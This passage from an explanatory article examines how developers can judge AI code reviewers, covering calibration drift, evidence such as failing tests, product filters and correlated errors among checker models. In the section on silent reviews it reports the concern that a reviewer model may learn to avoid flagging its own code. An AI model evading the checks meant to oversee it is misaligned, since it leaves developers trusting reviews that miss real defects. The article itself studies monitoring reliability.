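A developer is in a better position than these participants. She may know about a decision the model has never seen, and she can respond to a low score by opening another file instead of guessing. Scores could therefore help more in code review, although this experiment can't confirm it. Zhang and colleagues did give some participants a fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status, but this didn't significantly change how much they relied on the AI.

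Later results aren't much more encouraging. In the study of law questions described earlier, people did no better when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities than when they saw only its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports another experiment, in which participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer lowered their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. A score beside a comment may likewise do little to persuade a core developer who is already sure of her code.

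Bansal and colleagues found good results on beer reviews, but everyone who had the AI's help saw a confidence score, so the results don't show what the score contributes.

### Why scores drift

A curve that turns raw scores into probabilities is reliable only for comments like those used to fit it. Suppose the AI reviewer that is right about single functions 95% of the time and about cross-file questions 35% of the time gives both kinds of comment the same raw score. In a project where two thirds of the comments concern single functions, Platt scaling would turn that score into 0.75. If the team then uses the tool on a project where only one third do, 55% of the comments will be right. The score will be 20 percentage points too high, although the model hasn't changed.

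Spiess and colleagues found a more extreme case when they fitted curves to confidence scores for completed lines and applied them to whole functions. Average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, and expected calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Applying curves fitted on one collection of functions to a similar collection did little harm.

Confidence scores can be wrong on new comments even when the task stays the same. Lin and colleagues fitted the curves on 1,917 older review comments and tested them on 900 newer ones, mostly from different projects. CodeLlama's averaged scores reached only about 0.24 on the new comments, although it revised the code correctly 51.8% of the time. Using several curves reduced the problem, but the published results use the settings that worked best. The researchers estimate that finding good settings takes 20% to 40% of the new examples, or 180 to 360 comments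 with known outcomes.

A new model can also make the curve inaccurate. It may be more accurate at the same raw score, so the old curve would understate how reliable its comments are. Or it may give high scores more freely. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the later stages of training, which turn a model into a helpful assistant, often make its probabilities less well calibrated. A team won't know its curve is out of date if the vendor changes the model without notice.

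### What would count as a correct comment?

To fit or test a confidence score, somebody has to label examples as right or wrong, which is difficult even for code. In the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 9.7% of the security holes if a repair had to match the human fix exactly, 31.2% if it only had to make progress towards that fix, and 72.9% if the revised code had to pass a static analyser's checks. Scores of 0.1 and 0.7 could therefore both be calibrated for the same repair, depending on the standard.

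A review comment has no test suite to check it against, and "correct" could mean that the comment is true or that the team should act on it. In the study of replies to CodeRabbit, about half of the rejected comments may have been true but unimportant to the project. A score fitted to whether comments are true would be high for these, while one fitted to developers' decisions would be low. Either score could be useful, but a developer would need to know which one she was seeing.

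Resolved threads are the easiest labels to collect for training a confidence score, but whenever a developer goes along with a false alarm to avoid an argument, the score for similar false alarms will rise. If the tool hides low-scoring comments, developers never respond to them, so it gets no labels showing which of them were right.

Experts could label a random sample by hand, including some of the hidden comments. Spiess and colleagues found that rescaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to beat giving every example the same score, and that results kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. The 100 comments in the audit described earlier might therefore be enough for a first attempt. Experts can disagree about labels, as the two at Amazon did, so some would be wrong. The team would also have to repeat the work whenever the tool or the project changed substantially.

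## What can developers check when the reasoning stays hidden?

A developer doesn't need to know how an AI reviewer arrived at a comment if the comment comes with evidence she can run or look up. If the reviewer gives an input that should crash the program, she can try it. If the program crashes, the fault is real, whether the model found it by reasoning or by guessing.

### Evidence a developer can run or look up

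A counterexample input is a value for which the code does the wrong thing. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) shows a function that should open only files inside `/safedir`. It checks whether the file's full path begins with `/safedir`. An AI comment warns that a folder with a similar name could get around this check. The comment includes no counterexample, but a developer can easily think of one. The path `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` is outside the folder but still begins with `/safedir`, and one line of Python confirms that the check lets it through.

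The same comment warns about symlinks, which are entries in a folder that point to files elsewhere, and recommends comparing the paths with `os.path.commonpath`. That function would catch the similar name, but it only compares text, so a symlink inside the folder could still lead out of it. Evidence of a problem doesn't show that the suggested fix works, so the developer has to check the fix separately.

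A reproduction is a list of steps that makes a fault appear in the running program. A failing test is code that runs such steps and reports the result automatically. If the comment cites a line or a caller, the developer only has to read that code.

For the warning about the missing address, an AI reviewer could attach either of these tests:

```python
def test_shipping_cost():
    shipping_cost(Customer(address=None), basket)

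def test_nightly_job():
    abandon_basket(Customer(address=None), basket)
    run_nightly_job()
```

The first test fails at both shops, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The second test starts from something a real customer might do. It fails at the furniture shop, which proves the warning was correct.

The bookshop has no nightly job, so nobody could write the second test there. To reject the warning, the programmer still has to check every caller. Even if the AI reviewer lists them, she should search for `shipping_cost` herself, since the list may be incomplete. A text search can also miss a caller, because a Python program can call a function under another name.

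Evidence like this shortens verification, which can be slow. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports that developers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, spend an average of 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each warning from a static analyser, and that over 76% of the warnings are false. In the earlier model of when to check a comment, checking was never the best option if it took 20 minutes. If a failing test cuts that to five minutes, checking is the best option for any comment that has between an 8% and an 83% chance of being right.

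### What a test can't settle

A test can contain the same mistake as the comment it supports. Suppose the furniture shop offers free shipping on orders above $50, but the AI reviewer misreads this as $50 or more. It reports a bug and attaches a test in which a $50 order should ship free. The test fails even though the code is correct, so the developer has to check the test's expected result as well as whether it passes. A crash is usually stronger evidence of a bug than an unexpected number because few teams want their program to crash, although one team mentioned earlier did prefer an error to code that handled a null.

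A passing test is weak evidence against a review comment, because the test may never run the faulty code. This limits any filter that dismisses comments by running tests, including Jin and Chen's. Generating more tests automatically helps only to a degree. *Aletheia* (2026), which studies models that judge code without running it, notes that automatically generated tests often don't cover enough of a program's behaviour, and that the right result is hard to specify for open-ended tasks.

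Tests can miss real faults that rarely appear. If two processes occasionally overwrite each other's data, a test might pass a thousand times before it fails. Much design advice can't be tested at all, because no input will prove that a class has too many responsibilities. The developer can sometimes turn such a comment into a claim she can check, for example by counting the files she would have to edit to add a new payment method, but she still has to judge whether that number is too high.

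### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI's 2024 study is an early example of a trade-off that AI reviewers still face. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code that ChatGPT had written. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors also had to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

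CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example. But the models also reported imaginary bugs much more often than people did. CriticGPT reported fewer of these than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as "still quite high".

Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues had the model generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that included more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for the people using the critiques.

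When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions identified about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's own and included fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own. Deciding which comments to delete was relatively easy in this experiment because the code samples were short and self-contained. Contractors could usually tell from the code on the screen whether a doubtful comment was right, which the programmer at the bookshop can't do.

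### Products that check comments before posting them

Companies have since built filters into the reviewers themselves. Most published results come from companies that make or use the tools, and few include enough detail for an outsider to repeat the measurement.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex. They accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. In their formula, a comment is worth posting if its expected value is positive:

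Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real problem wastes 60 minutes if nobody fixes it, and checking a comment takes 5 minutes. Suppose also that each false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes, because it distracts the developer and makes her less willing to read the next comment. A comment is then worth posting if its chance of being right is above 15/70, or about 21%. Once it is in front of her, it is worth checking if that chance is above 8%. The tool should be more selective than the developer because posting a false alarm does this additional harm.

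OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it had only the diff. Training it for review helped further. At OpenAI, developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of the reactions to comments are positive. Developers often make these changes with help from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, so a change doesn't prove that a person judged the comment correct.

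Anthropic's reviewer also verifies its candidate comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The share of the company's pull requests that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines average 7.5 findings, and those with fewer than 50 average 0.5.

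The 1% figure may understate how many findings are wrong, because an engineer may ignore a false alarm without marking it. Google's developers rated about 10% of AutoCommenter's review comments. If Anthropic's engineers rated findings at the same rate, the findings they marked as false alarms would be 1% of all findings but about 10% of the rated ones.

*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes Uber's AI code reviewer, in which one model writes comments and another gives each a confidence score. The minimum score for posting depends on the programming language, the type of comment and the part of the system that wrote it. Later steps merge similar comments and remove types that developers have tended to find unhelpful. Engineers who rate the comments mark 75% as useful, and Uber counts about 65% as addressed.

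Uber checks whether an author has addressed a comment by running the reviewer five more times on the final version of the code. If none of the runs produces a similar comment, the original counts as addressed. This works poorly for false alarms that appear at random. If a false alarm has a 20% chance of appearing in each run, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being absent from all five, so about a third of such comments would count as addressed even if nobody changed the code.

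Uber also says that authors address only 51% of human comments, but this figure comes from internal audits that counted a comment only if the author considered it a bug and fixed it in the same change. So the two percentages don't show that the AI's comments are better. A report on a later talk about the tool by AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference, gives a similar rate of 67% but notes that Uber claims improved accuracy without defining how it was evaluated.

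### When a second model agrees

A second model's approval can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often it approves wrong comments. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a confirmed comment is right. Let *p* be the share of all comments that are right, *s* the share of right comments that the checker confirms, and *f* the share of wrong comments that it confirms:

P(right, given confirmed) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

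Suppose an AI reviewer posts 100 comments, and half of them are right. The table compares two checkers that each confirm 90% of the right comments. One also confirms 20% of the wrong comments, while the other confirms 70% of them because it tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

| | Confirms 20% of wrong comments | Confirms 70% of wrong comments |
|---|---|---|
| Right comments confirmed | 45 | 45 |
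| Wrong comments confirmed | 10 | 35 |
| Chance that a confirmed comment is right | 45/55, or 82% | 45/80, or 56% |
| Chance that an unconfirmed comment is right | 5/45, or 11% | 5/20, or 25% |

Without a checker, each comment has a 50% chance of being right. The checker that shares the reviewer's mistakes raises this only to 56%, though the developer sees the same "confirmed" label in both cases.

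Studies of other tasks suggest shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or have the same architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures this for models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together.

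With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. If a checker confirmed 60% of an AI reviewer's wrong comments, a confirmed comment in the example would be right 60% of the time. This is a rough guide, since choosing between two answers differs from checking a claim about code.

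Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain and colleagues made a group of ten judges by giving each of five smaller open-weight models two different prompts, and found an average error correlation of 0.206. They estimate that *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* provide as much information about the average error rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For this group, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges.

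Using leading models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. Their average error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the open-weight models were also less accurate, which can outweigh the benefit of independent errors. A majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

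*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The study could not determine why, but possible causes include similar training and a shared tendency to read instructions too literally.

In code review, missing context is another reason for shared mistakes. If both models are given only the bookshop's diff, the checker will probably confirm the false alarm, whichever company made the checker. A checker that reads the checkout page might catch the mistake. The Tencent study supports using a different source of information. Its most effective method combined a language model with static analysis, which worked out the conditions the program must meet to reach the suspected fault. The combination removed 94% to 98% of the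 false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. However, most of the study's methods did worst on null-pointer warnings, the type most like the two shops' warning.

InfoQ (2026) reports that LinkedIn treats it as strong evidence when several of its review agents find the same problem independently. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agents share. If they use the same model and read the same files, four matching comments may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

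### What silence is worth

A review with no comments is useful evidence that a change is sound, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose 20 out of 100 changes contain a defect, and the AI reviewer comments on half of the defective changes and none of the sound ones. Of the 90 changes it leaves without a comment, 10 are defective, so the chance of a defect falls from 20% to about 11%.

This figure depends heavily on recall. If the reviewer caught 80% of the defective changes, 4 of the 84 changes without a comment would be defective, or about 5%. If it caught 20%, the figure would be 17%, hardly better than with no review. A tool that posts only its most certain findings may therefore deserve more trust when it comments and less when it doesn't. Missed problems are one reason Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

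A lack of comments from the reviewer may be even weaker evidence that code is sound when the same model wrote it. OpenAI tested its reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed, and it caught more of them in human-written code than in code by Codex. The reviewer still seems to produce useful comments on both kinds of code, but OpenAI says it has no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

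A pull request may also have no comments because it wasn't reviewed. Uber's tool skips configuration files, generated code and experimental folders. If Anthropic's reviewer fails or times out, it posts no findings and doesn't retry. Anthropic says the pull request's status entry reports the error or timeout, but the failure doesn't block the merge. A developer who looks only for comments could mistake a failed review for one that found no problems.

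A team can estimate recall by inserting known bugs into test changes, as OpenAI's contractors did, and counting how many the tool reports. If it catches 25 out of 50, its recall on such bugs is 50%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The inserted bugs should resemble the team's own past defects, because invented bugs can differ from real ones. The team can also record which changes got no comments and see how many later needed a fix. This method uses real defects, but it takes months and misses bugs that nobody has found yet.

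### Keeping a track record by type of comment

An average across all comments can hide large differences between types. LinkedIn compared 5,230 of its AI reviewer's comments with the code that developers eventually merged. According to InfoQ, developers accepted 63.9% of the suggestions overall, but 80% for logic errors, 43.5% for refactoring and 40.6% for security fixes. DoorDash, a food delivery company, tracks high- and critical-severity findings separately. Engineers changed the code before merging in response to 60.2% of the 2,256 such findings that had been settled.

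Acceptance rates don't show which type of comment is most often right. Security suggestions at LinkedIn may have been wrong more often, or they may have been harder to check or more work to apply. To tell these apart, a team needs an audit like the one described earlier, with separate samples for each type. In this invented example, someone who knows the code checks 20 applied comments and 20 ignored comments of each type:

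| Type of comment | Posted | Applied | Right, of 20 applied | Right, of 20 ignored | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible crash | 200 | 120 (60%) | 18 | 4 | 62% |
| Security | 80 | 32 (40%) | 19 | 14 | 80% |
| Documentation | 300 | 240 (80%) | 10 | 2 | 42% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for precision, which for security gives 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%. Developers apply security comments least often, although those comments are right most often, and ignore about 34 correct ones. They apply most documentation comments, although half of the ones they apply are wrong. The samples are small, so the estimates could be off by 10 to 18 percentage points, but they are still precise enough to separate security from documentation.

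A team that relied on developers' reactions might switch off the security comments in this example. Uber's tool removes types of comment that its developers have received poorly, which can cut noise but can also make the developers' mistakes permanent. An audit of ignored comments protects against this. Similarly, when a developer at Tencent dismisses a static analyser's warning as false, another reviewer checks it. Rechecking every dismissed comment from an AI reviewer would take a lot of work, but a team could recheck all the security comments and a sample of the rest.

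The types should reflect where a tool is likely to go wrong. A team might separate comments about a single function from those that depend on other files, and comments with a failing test from those without one. There should be few enough types that each collects a useful number of examples. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's reviewer, which is built around a detailed list of review rules, so each comment already has a type. With other tools, somebody has to sort the comments, perhaps with a language model's help.

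Each entry in the record should include the date and, if the vendor discloses it, the tool's version. The team can then tell which results predate a change and when to audit a new sample.

### What reviewers of AI-written code accept as evidence

Two studies from 2026 asked developers what they need when they can't question the author of a piece of code. Both studies are about people reviewing AI-written code, so they apply to AI reviewers only by analogy. But either way, a developer has to judge a model's work and can't rely on the model's account of it.

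In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They asked each practitioner what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it, first for human-written code and then for AI-written code.

| | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
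| Their own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |

However, the share of developers who said they run or inspect tests to check difficult logic rose from 52.1% for human-written code to 65.0% for AI-written code. They seem to use tests to investigate AI-written code but are less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve it. Rahman and colleagues point out that an AI-generated test may repeat a wrong assumption in the code or miss the behaviour that matters. They suggest that tools should distinguish tests that a model merely generated from tests whose expected results someone has checked independently. An AI reviewer could label its tests the same way, so a developer would know that nobody had yet confirmed that a $50 order should ship free.

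The survey relies on respondents' accounts of what they do and includes no observed reviews, so it can't show whether their own reasoning is more reliable than the tests.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk et al., 2026) presents a design, developed with 17 practitioners, for a tool to review AI-written changes to several files. When the participants voted on which problems were dangerous, trust received 12 of the 17 votes. A reviewer using the tool starts with an overview of the change, then looks at individual files, and then at small groups of related edits. The tool marks files and lines as riskier if the team has rarely changed them. This signal comes from the project's history, so a developer can check it without knowing anything about the model.

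The design also includes a "Judge", an AI model that marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts are as opaque as the code's author, and recommend using them only to direct a reviewer's attention. A green light would then mean that the code can be reviewed later, but wouldn't show that it is correct.

In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 67% agreed that the tool would help them assess how trustworthy a change is. 63% expected reviewing to take less effort overall than with their current tools, and 52% expected the same of judging trustworthiness. The practitioners had only watched an animation of the prototype, so the survey measured its appeal, not whether it would help them catch mistakes.
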